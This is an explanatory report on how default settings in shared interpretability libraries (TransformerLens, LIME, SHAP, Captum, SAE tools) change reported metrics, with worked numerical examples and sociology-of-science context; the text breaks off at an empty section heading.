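# How Shared Open-Source Software Sets the Metrics of Interpretability Research

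## How a number in an interpretability paper is produced

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the internal mechanisms of such models as largely opaque in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch this report follows most closely, measure what happens inside a model and run experiments on its parts. They do much of this work with a few shared code libraries. Each library has defaults, the values it uses when the researcher sets none, and a single percentage in a paper can depend on many of them.

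A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one point inside it for one token. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

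Researchers test whether an activation matters by replacing it and measuring how the output changes, a method called ablation. The replacement may be zero, the activation's average over many texts, or its value on another text. A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out one behavior, such as completing a name. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behavior remains.

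Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that one activation seems to mix many concepts. An SAE is a small, separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is either on or off for a given token. Researchers hope that a person can read the texts where a latent is on and name what they have in common.

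### From a loaded model to a plotted score

TransformerLens is a library for loading language models and reading or changing their activations. Its *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated printout of the library's main source file, shows the defaults for most of the steps below.

The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, for example, describes an experiment to find where in the model a person's surname is represented. The first prompt introduces the person by first name and surname, Hart, and later repeats the first name, so the correct next word is "Hart". The second prompt is identical except that the surname is Carroll.

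The first line of code loads the model and, by default, rewrites its weights to make them easier to analyze without changing its predictions. One of these rewrites shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount so that their mean is zero. This changes the logits but not the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The raw logit for "Hart" therefore depends on this setting, but the logit difference, which is the logit for "Hart" minus the logit for "Carroll", does not. In version 3, the TransformerLens developers reversed the default for their new loading method, which leaves the weights unchanged unless the researcher asks for the rewrite.

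Next the software cuts the text into tokens and puts a special start token in front, even for most models trained without one. According to the documentation, attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, tend to use the first position as a resting state and so lose information about whatever word is there. Results seem to be better in practice with the extra token, but it also moves every word one position along, and the documentation traces most off-by-one position errors to this. The software adds the token only to plain text. Ready-made token numbers have a start token only if the researcher included one, so two people can run the same sentence and give the model different inputs. By default, the software also cuts off the end of any text that is too long for the model, without raising an error.

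The researcher then records activations or changes them. To change them, the researcher attaches a hook, a small function that runs at a chosen point in the network and can overwrite the activation there. The library supplies no replacement value, so the researcher has to write one or copy one from somewhere. In the tutorial, replacing the residual stream at a single position in layer 6 with its value from the other prompt is enough to change the model's answer to "Carroll". The code rejects a hook on the separate output of each attention head until the researcher switches on an option for it. Hooks that a researcher adds directly to the model stay in place until they are cleared, so a forgotten hook alters every later measurement in the session.

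TransformerLens returns logits by default, and the tutorial computes its metric, the logit difference, from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 on the Hart prompt, −2 on the Carroll prompt, and −1 on the Hart prompt after the swap. The swap has moved the logit difference by 4 of the 5 points that separate the two prompts, so a paper would report 80%.

Researchers who care about the model's predictions in general use the loss instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When a researcher requests the loss, TransformerLens by default averages it over every position in every text and returns one number. A text with 900 predicted tokens therefore counts nine times as much as a text with 100. If the long text has an average loss of 3 and the short one an average loss of 5, TransformerLens returns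 3.2, while averaging the two texts' means gives 4.

Even the figure of 3.2 is right only if padding is excluded from the average. Texts in one batch must have equal length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones, on the right unless the tokenizer specifies otherwise. Ordinarily, the code builds a mask to mark the filler only when the padding is on the left. With padding on the right, the loss function receives no mask, so the average includes the filler positions unless the researcher supplies a mask or does the averaging by hand. Noticing this would take a careful reading of the source code, since it can't be detected from the printed number.

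Many results also depend on a threshold. A researcher looking for a circuit keeps only the components whose ablation changes the score by more than some cutoff. An SAE library counts a latent as dead if it has not fired within a window of configurable length. Targets for such numbers also circulate outside papers. Nous Research, an AI developer, publishes an instruction file for AI agents that work with SAELens, a library for training SAEs. Its targets include fewer than 5% dead latents and more than 90% explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs), and its checklist includes monitoring the metrics in Weights & Biases, an online service for recording training runs. An agent or student who follows the file will tune the SAE until the logged numbers meet the targets, regardless of which formulas produce them.

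The software's logs also limit what anyone can check later. If a run stored only one mean per step, a researcher who wants the spread across texts has to run it again. The last step is to plot the results. The tutorial repeats the swap for every layer and position and shows the scores as a colored grid. Plotting software commonly stretches its color scale from the smallest value to the largest, so one very strong cell can make moderate effects look like no effect.

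### Two ways to average a ratio

Like many scores in this field, the 80% above is a ratio: an error or an effect divided by some scale. There are two natural ways to average such ratios over multiple samples, and they can give very different results.

Say an SAE reconstructs two activations. The first has an error of 10 on a scale of 100, so the error is 10% of the scale. The second has an error of 0.9 on a scale of 1, which is 90%. One formula adds up the errors, adds up the scales, and divides:

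(10 + 0.9) / (100 + 1) = 10.9 / 101 ≈ 11%

The other takes each sample's own ratio and averages the results:

(10% + 90%) / 2 = 50%

Both lines use the same SAE and data. The ratio of sums weights each sample by its scale, so the first activation gets 100/101 of the weight, about 99%, and the small, badly reconstructed one has little effect. The mean of ratios gives each sample half the weight, so the small one raises the average.

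Both formulas are arithmetically sound. The ratio of sums measures what fraction of all the variation the SAE missed, and the mean of ratios measures how badly it does on a typical sample. A practical weakness of the mean of ratios is that it can become extremely large when a scale is close to zero. If the second scale shrinks from 1 to 0.01 and the error stays at 0.9, that sample's ratio becomes 9,000% and the mean of ratios jumps to 4,505%, while the ratio of sums stays at about 11%.

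The gap between the two has an exact form:

ratio of sums = mean of ratios + (covariance of scale and ratio) / (mean scale)

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, the large sample has the small ratio, so the covariance is negative, at −19.8. Dividing it by the mean scale of 50.5 gives −0.39, and 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. If a method does equally well on large and small samples, the covariance is zero and both formulas give the same result. But a researcher can't assume this in advance, and a reader can't check it from the final percentage alone. Explained variance is a score of this type, and SAE researchers have computed it both ways under the same name.

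### Why such settings go unnoticed

Sociologists of science were studying how researchers come to overlook their own tools long before these libraries existed. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued that infrastructure is a relation between a thing and the people who work with it. For example, a cook treats the water supply as part of making dinner, while a plumber treats it as the job. Three of the eight properties they listed bear directly on software defaults: people learn infrastructure as they join a community and then take it for granted, it inherits the limitations of the installed base it grows on, and it becomes visible when it breaks.

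Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, software built to help some 1,400 biologists in about 120 laboratories share data on the nematode *C. elegans*. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists at 25 laboratories. Most praised the system, but most never signed on. It ran on Unix workstations, and steps the designers considered trivial, such as choosing the right version of a windowing program, stopped biologists who had nobody to ask. Some people reported using the system when they did not. In one large city with several listed user sites, one of the researchers spent almost a week looking for a user and found only people who knew of somebody at another laboratory.

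If this account is right, newcomers to a shared interpretability library will learn its defaults as they learn to do the research, and people will notice settings when they combine two tools. A student whose first notebook adds a start token will learn that this is how to run a model. Tuned Lens, a library that reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer, provides a small example of settings becoming noticeable. Its tutorial for use with TransformerLens switches off one of the loading defaults. A comment in the code explains that Tuned Lens applies the final normalization step itself, so that step must not already be folded into the unembedding matrix. People who use only one of the two libraries have little reason to learn that the setting exists.

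When TransformerLens stopped rewriting weights by default, its developers provided a one-line command that restores the old behavior, because existing analyses depend on it. Old defaults will probably survive this way for years after the people who chose them have changed their minds.

It is less clear how far to trust the point about breakdown. *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016), a blog post on the research tradition, notes that the claim is often repeated but also contested. Some people, like the plumber, look at the pipes every day. Similarly, a library's maintainers know its defaults, and a curious user can read the source without waiting for anything to fail. The worm study is also better evidence about obstacles that users plainly noticed than about a working tool that nobody sees, because the system never became infrastructure for most of the biologists.

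In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Joan Fujimura asked how so many laboratories had come to study cancer in the same way within a few years. Her answer was a "standardized package" of a theory and a set of techniques. The theory was that normal cellular genes can turn into cancer genes (oncogenes). The techniques were for cutting, copying and reading DNA, and had become routine by the early 1980s. Separating pieces of DNA by weight had once required "golden hands" at the centrifuge, but most laboratories could use the standard procedures and equipment that came later. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes in 1982. Researchers could order enzymes and gene probes by mail.

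Each of these standard tools removed what Fujimura calls moments of discretion. It put the choices about what to do to which material, and for what purpose, inside a "black box", so a scientist could focus on something else. The package also supplied "doable" problems, which a young researcher could finish, publish and get funded. By 1984, she found, scientists were joining the bandwagon mainly because it was already a bandwagon. The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabeling, since the agency had no oncogene category before 1983, but scientists who relabeled their work to fit were also joining the bandwagon.

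Her argument, applied to a code library, implies that the library will spread quickly because it saves labor, and that researchers will favor questions it makes easy to answer. It also implies that papers will stop mentioning decisions once they are built into the tool, because nobody thinks of them as decisions any more.

The main demonstration notebook for the TransformerLens library states that the library is meant to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as small as possible. The developers wrote a single implementation for many models so that users can run the same analysis on another model by changing the model name. They concede in *Getting Started* that this made the code hard to read. The official tutorial list recommends a notebook of exploratory techniques with the words "Steal liberally from this!", but also warns that the notebook is less concerned with rigor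 than with quickly grasping what is going on. Someone who copies code from the notebook gets its settings without that warning.

Later historians have given tools less weight in explaining the rise of the oncogene theory. According to research described by MIT's program in science, technology and society, a federal cancer-virus program contributed directly to the theory's rise through long-term planning and networks of contracted laboratories. Fujimura discusses that program too, but mostly as a sponsor under attack that needed a success to show Congress. If planning and money were major causes, then a technique can spread widely without its convenience being the main reason, and the same could be true of a code library that happens to support the models everyone wants to study. Fujimura left it as an empirical question whether packages matter as much in other fields. Neither she nor Star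 and Ruhleder measured whether a built-in choice had changed a scientific result, which would require changing the setting and rerunning the analysis.

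## Settings in the feature attribution toolkits, 2016 to 2021

Researchers have run that kind of test on feature attribution tools, an older family of interpretability tools. These tools give each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the scores might show that the applicant's debts mattered more than their age. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are popular methods from 2016 and 2017. Each needs at least one setting with no single correct value, and libraries often supply a default when the user doesn't choose one.

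### LIME's kernel width

LIME is based on the idea that even a complicated model may look simple close to a particular input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed making many altered copies of the input, running the model on each, and giving less weight to copies further from the original. The software then fits a linear model to the weighted results, whose coefficients are the explanation. In one test, a text classifier was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, but LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host".

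The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For tables, LIME's documentation gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 2.37 for ten columns. For images, the default is 0.25. The width for tables began to depend on the number of columns in version 0.1.1.17, according to the changelog copied in Safety CLI's *Lime*, which lists 0.2.0.1 as the latest version.

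Other libraries that offer LIME have different defaults. The R version sets the width to the square root of the number of features, which is 3.16 for ten features, according to SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online book. DIANNA, a Python toolkit, calls the original LIME code but passes it a default width of 25 regardless of the number of columns, as its *Source code for lime_tabular* shows. Version 1.1.0 of Xplique, a toolkit from DEEL-AI, has a default width of 45 and draws only 150 altered copies per input, while the original draws 1,000 for images and 5,000 for tables.

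*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a formula for the effect of these widths. By default, LIME cuts each column of a table into four bins with equal shares of the data, and counts the columns, k, in which a copy falls into a different bin from the original. The copy's weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the width. With ten columns and LIME's documented default width of 0.75 × √columns, a copy that differs in all ten gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that differs in none. With DIANNA's width of 25, the same copy gets 0.99, so the explanation is hardly local. The paper misstates LIME's default as √(0.75 × columns), which would raise the 0.41 to 0.51.

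On a model trained on wine data, varying the width changed the sign of a coefficient, so a feature that seemed to raise the prediction at one width seemed to lower it at another.

The number of bins can matter even more. Suppose a linear model has a feature whose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and LIME explains an input where that feature is 1. LIME's coefficient is the model's true coefficient times a factor, which is the center of the input's bin minus the average of the other bins' centers. With four bins, the centers are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, the input is in the bin centered on 2.5, and the factor is 3.33. With five bins, the input is in the bin centered on 0, the other centers are −8, −4, 4 and 8, and the factor is 0. LIME then gives the feature a coefficient of 0, however strongly the model depends on it. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features,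 all ten coefficients dropped to about zero.

They still thought the default width was satisfactory, because the trouble with signs seemed to occur at small widths. They also proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the true ones, and that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero.

### SHAP's background data

SHAP scores features using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is how much the model's output changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a weighted regression like LIME's recovers these values if it uses one particular kernel, so users don't have to choose a kernel width. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model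 predictions* (2016), reported that this kernel divides non-linear effects among the features quite differently from LIME's standard kernel.

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so SHAP must fill in values for the features it has not yet revealed to the model. It usually takes these values from a background dataset that the user supplies. SHAP's documentation for tree models recommends using 100 to 1,000 random rows.

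Correlated features require a further choice. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the original approximations assume features are independent. For tree models, SHAP has two options. The "interventional" option fills in hidden features from the background rows, even if this creates unlikely combinations. The "tree_path_dependent" option needs no background data. When the tree splits on a hidden feature, the software follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it.

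In this invented example, a decision tree outputs 1 (approve the loan) only if the applicant has both a job and savings, and it splits on the job first. Of the ten applicants in the training data, five had neither, four had both, and one had a job but no savings. A new applicant has both. The table shows the average output at each stage, with the same ten applicants as background data.

| Revealed so far | Tree paths | Background data |
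|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Job | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job and savings | 1 | 1 |

With tree paths, the job adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.45, and savings get 0.15. With background data, the job adds 0 or 0.5, so it gets 0.25, and savings get 0.35. The most important feature changes from the job to savings, although the model, the applicant and the data are the same.

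In SHAP's older documentation, the default is "interventional". Version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), changed it to "auto", which uses the interventional option if the user passes background data and uses tree paths otherwise. A researcher can therefore move from one column of the table to the other by leaving out one argument. The developers did not add a log message for when the software uses only a sample of the background data until version 0.52.0, in May 2026. In that release they also moved a warning about large datasets out of code that could never run.

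The default scale also depends on the model. SHAP explains the log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model and the probability for a scikit-learn random forest, so the raw values from the two are not comparable.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. This can be misleading on its own. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Their solution, integrated gradients, is to pick a baseline input that stands for the absence of the features, move in a straight line from there to the real input, and average the gradient along the way. Feature i gets the score

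IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

The function f = 2a + 3b has a gradient of 2 for a and 3 for b everywhere. At the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 2 for a and 3 for b. A baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 for a, because a has the same value in the input and the baseline, and still gives 3 for b. Both results are complete, because the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which is 5 - 0 = 5 for the first baseline and 5 - 2 = 3 for the second.

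Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, which would rule out (1, 0). But f is also zero at (3, −2), and that baseline gives attributions of −4 and 9. For images, they suggest a black baseline. A black pixel in the input then equals its baseline, so the difference between the two is zero and the pixel gets no credit, even if the picture is of a black cat. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared several alternatives in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) and discussed the assumptions behind each.

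Captum is an attribution library for the PyTorch framework. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* states that the user needs to choose the baseline carefully. If the user doesn't choose one, the software uses zero for every feature, according to Captum's unversioned documentation page *Integrated Gradients*. In photographs preprocessed by subtracting an average color, a common practice, zero represents that average color rather than black.

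Captum approximates the integral with 50 steps by default, while Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300. Captum places the steps by Gauss-Legendre quadrature by default, while Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* describes a trapezoidal rule. Too few steps cause errors. For the function that goes flat, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, five evenly spaced steps starting at the baseline give an attribution of 1.2 instead of 1. Captum can report this error by comparing the sum of the scores with the total they should reach, but this check is off by default. The check wouldn't help with the choice of baseline, since (0, 0) and (1, 0) both pass it.

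*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the method's straight line with a different path, but still starts from a baseline such as a black image.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much popular methods disagree when explaining the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so the researchers based six measures on these concerns. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both.

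"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news articles and one set of images. For the news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a neural network that predicted whether criminal defendants were high-risk, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.90 over patches of the image, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over pixels. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

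Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they would resolve such a disagreement, 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favorite method, or indicated that the participant did not know.

Sampling noise is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. But they were comparing methods, so their figures do not show how much of the disagreement comes from settings like the kernel width or the baseline. Some of it comes from how the methods define importance. For f = 2a + 3b at the input (3, 1), the plain gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline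 gives 6 and 3. Both are correct, but they rank the features in opposite orders. This probably explains why, in the tabular data, integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input but disagreed with the plain gradient. A single setting controls this difference in Captum, which multiplies by the distance from the baseline by default.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes one way to reduce disagreement between explanation methods, by making their agreement part of a model's training objective. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right when the model was trained to produce it.

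### Testing attributions by removing features

Tests that remove the features a method ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls also depend on the baseline, because the software has to replace those features with something. The same problem arises when researchers ablate activations in language models. With f = 2a + 3b at (1, 1) and zero as the replacement, removing b lowers the output by 3 and removing a lowers it by 2, so a method that ranks b first does best. If each feature is instead replaced with its average, say 0 for a and 0.8 for b, removing b lowers the output by only 0.6 and removing a still lowers it by 2, so a method that ranks a first does best.

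Removing pixels also produces images unlike those the model saw in training, so its output may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to address this. As *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it, ROAR removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the model on the altered images and measures the drop in accuracy, with a large drop counting as a good score. But if every removed pixel gets the same fixed value, the shape of the removed region still carries information. Suppose a method picks out exactly the pixels of a bird. The retrained model can learn to recognize the bird-shaped hole, so its accuracy stays high and the method scores badly even though it located the bird precisely.

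In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong and colleagues tested ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which fills in each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbors plus noise. They trained more than 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using eight attribution methods and different shares of removed pixels. A network trained to detect filled-in pixels did much worse at this with the noisy filling than with a fixed value. The noisy filling also made results more consistent across versions of the test, and brought the results with retraining closer to those without retraining, which needs much less computation. Some of the earlier differences between tests were therefore due to the fill value rather than the attribution methods.

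ROAD relies on neighboring pixels being similar, so it works only for images. Researchers can also improve a ROAD score without learning anything about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring the attribution map, or replacing each score with the highest one nearby, lowered the model's accuracy after removal in most comparisons, which counts as a better result.

In December 2025, researchers ranked attribution methods for a ResNet-50 image classifier with a removal test that involves no retraining, and the ranking still depended heavily on the fill value, or baseline. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed the information and kept the images reasonably close to normal ones, and there seemed to be a trade-off between the two.

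Evaluation libraries have standardized the tests for explanations. Hedström and colleagues built Quantus, an open-source toolkit, so that researchers could run these tests with shared code. Quantus sorts its metrics into six groups. Faithfulness metrics include the removal tests, robustness metrics check whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and localization metrics check whether the scores fall on the right object. The other groups are complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, adopts the same six groups for its own framework. Researchers continue to add to the toolkit. For example, *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) contributed a measure that works with many of the existing ones.

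Shared code removes one reason for two papers to get different numbers. But sorting metrics into groups does not settle which metric to use, or whether to replace removed pixels with black, gray or noise. The user makes those choices, or the software's defaults apply. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* still describes variability in how researchers evaluate explanations as a significant barrier to standardization.

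## TransformerLens and how it loads a model, 2022 to 2026

TransformerLens applies some settings when it loads a model, and they stay in effect for every measurement that follows. The settings in LIME, SHAP and Captum take effect later, when a method explains a prediction.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the AI company Anthropic, where he had worked with Chris Olah on reverse engineering transformers, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2023). In a note still on the library's front page, Nanda says he was extremely frustrated with the open-source tools of the time. Good software existed for using and training models, but there was very little for looking inside them. He modeled the core features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool built by Nelson Elhage and Olah. An early version, called EasyTransformer, supplied the code for a Redwood Research study of indirect object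 identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that Mary gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to name John as the recipient.

Nanda also wrote much of what newcomers read. He intended *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* as a canonical source for the field's concepts, and he trained a set of small models that the library can load. Callum McDougall's ARENA course teaches interpretability through TransformerLens, with exercises and, according to the library's description, plenty of snippets to copy. The project's research gallery lists papers on circuit discovery, on how small networks learn arithmetic, and on the Tuned Lens. A student could get the ideas, exercises, software and models from closely connected sources, which resembles what Fujimura meant by a standardized package.

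It is harder to say how many researchers use the library or which loading settings they choose. There seems to be no published count of papers that state or change these settings. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) lists the loading steps in an appendix and calls them standard. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) do the same, and all three justify one of the steps with almost exactly the same sentence. The convention evidently spread from paper to paper as well as through the software. But these papers are easy to find because they describe their settings, so they can't be used to estimate how many others leave them out.

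### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

In many transformers, each layer normalizes the residual stream before using it. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ, and adds a learned bias β. The layer then multiplies the result by its weights W and adds its own bias b. Scaling followed by multiplication is just another multiplication, so the two sets of weights can become one. If n is the vector after the subtraction and division, then

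(n × γ + β)W + b = nW\* + b\*, where W\* = diag(γ)W and b\* = βW + b

Here diag(γ) is a matrix with the scales on its diagonal. Suppose the residual stream is (7, 3). Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, so n = (1, −1). With γ = (3, 2) and β = (1, 0), LayerNorm outputs (4, −2). A neuron with weights (1, 2) and no bias then receives 4 − 4 = 0. After folding, the neuron has weights (3, 4) and a bias of 1, and it receives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 as before.

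TransformerLens' technical notes, *further comments*, argue that it never makes sense to treat γ and W as separate objects. They also warn against multiplying the residual stream directly by a layer's weights and forgetting the normalization in between, a mistake that folding makes less serious.

For LayerNorm models, the same setting also centers the weights that read from the residual stream. The coordinates of n always add up to zero, so adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights doesn't change what it receives. The software subtracts the mean of the weights, so (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The neuron still receives −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.

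Folding and centering do change comparisons between weights. A second neuron with raw weights (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first, so they look much alike. After folding and centering, its weights are (2, −2) and the similarity is −1, so the two neurons respond in opposite directions. Using only two coordinates exaggerates the effect, but *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives this reason for the processing, which removes components that have no effect on the model so that similarities computed from the weights average zero.

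Folding can also expose a hidden bias. GPT-2 has no bias on its output logits, but folding turns the β of its last LayerNorm into a bias for each token in the vocabulary. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, these biases track how common a token is, at about 7 for a comma and "the" and −3.8 for obscure strings. They are 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary". By the notebook's estimate, this gap of 1.30 is about a third of the effect of the IOI circuit. The gap alone makes "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary".

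Folding does not change the model's output, so the preference for "John" exists without it too. On the notebook's prompts, the correct name leads by 4.28 when it is "John" and by 2.74 when it is "Mary". The bias alone would produce a larger gap in the same direction. A researcher who uses only prompts where the answer is "John" could credit the circuit with part of a preference that exists regardless of the sentence.

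### Centering and moving biases

Another default setting centers the weights that write to the residual stream. Suppose a layer adds (4, 1, 1) to the stream. If the model uses LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean before the next layer reads the stream, so the loading code can subtract it in advance and have the layer add (2, −1, −1) instead. The model's predictions stay the same, but the vector's length drops from 4.24 to 2.45, so a plot of residual stream norms (the lengths of these vectors) depends on the setting. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to make models faster. It builds the centering into earlier layers so that RMSNorm, which needs less computation, can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's function.

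RMSNorm, the normalization that takes less compute, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean. Llama and Mistral models are trained with it, so centering their weights would be an error. For example, centering changes (4, 1, 1) to (2, −1, −1). RMSNorm turns the first into (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) and the second into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), so the next layer would get a different input. The version 2 code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* skips centering for these models, gives a warning, and folds only the scale. For OLMo 2, which normalizes after each layer instead of before it, later code turns off both folding and the centering of the writing weights.

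This is easy to overlook when writing a methods section. *Context Copying Modulation* justifies centering by saying that the model applies a LayerNorm whenever it interacts with the residual stream. That is false for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are among the models it studies.

Centering the unembedding is the rewrite that shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. Logits of (5, 3, 1) become (2, 0, −2), but their differences and the probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% stay the same. The argument for centering is that a component can add the same amount to every logit without affecting the prediction. A head that adds 4 to all three logits seems to support the correct token by 4, but after centering its contribution is 0.

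Some models put their logits through a soft cap, a curve that flattens large values, so centering the logits first changes the output probabilities. With a hypothetical cap of 5 and the usual formula, 5 × tanh(logit/5), the logits (5, 3, 1) become about (3.8, 2.7, 1.0), a gap of 1.1 between the top two tokens. Centering first turns the same logits into (2, 0, −2), which the cap maps to about (1.9, 0, −1.9), a gap of 1.9. TransformerLens switches centering off for such models.

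The remaining rewrite concerns attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of value vectors from earlier positions and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O. Each value vector is v plus a fixed bias b_V. Since the attention weights a add up to 1, the bias comes out of the average unchanged:

Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + b_V)W_O = Σ aⱼvⱼW_O + b_V W_O

The last term is the same for every text, so the software adds it to the bias of the whole attention layer and sets b_V to zero. This changes the share of the output credited to each head but leaves the layer's total output the same.

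This changes what ablation removes. Suppose a head contributes 3 on some text plus a constant 2 from its value bias. Setting its value vectors to zero removes 5 from the raw model but only 3 from the processed one, where the constant belongs to the layer instead of the head. The demonstration notebook ablates one head in GPT-2 small this way, and the loss rises from 4.00 to 5.45. Without the default processing, the same code would also remove the constant and would probably give a different loss. Replacing the head's activation with its average avoids the problem because the average includes the same constant.

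All these equivalences assume exact arithmetic. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding error can send a token to a different subnetwork, which causes a larger error. In tests on the model Mixtral at half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002. *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

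### The start token

The start token that the library puts in front of plain text is a different kind of default, because it changes the model's input and so can change its predictions. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention the start token receives reduces the total left for the other tokens. For example, a head that divides its attention equally between two words gives each 0.5. If an added start token receives 0.6 and the head's scores for the two words stay the same, each word gets 0.2.

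The start token also distorts averages over positions. *residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward*, a post about GPT-2 XL, leaves the start token out of its averaged plots because it behaves differently from other tokens. In a hypothetical example, if nine tokens have a norm of 100 and the start token has a norm of 3,000, the average is 390, which is far from the norm of any of the ten tokens.

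Leaving out the start token can also affect a model's behavior. Nanda trained his own small models with one, and the notebook warns that they will likely break without it. The library adds the token by default, but the settings for individual models can override this, as they do for the BLOOM family. Someone who runs the same script on several models may therefore be adding the token for some and not for others.

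### Direct logit attribution

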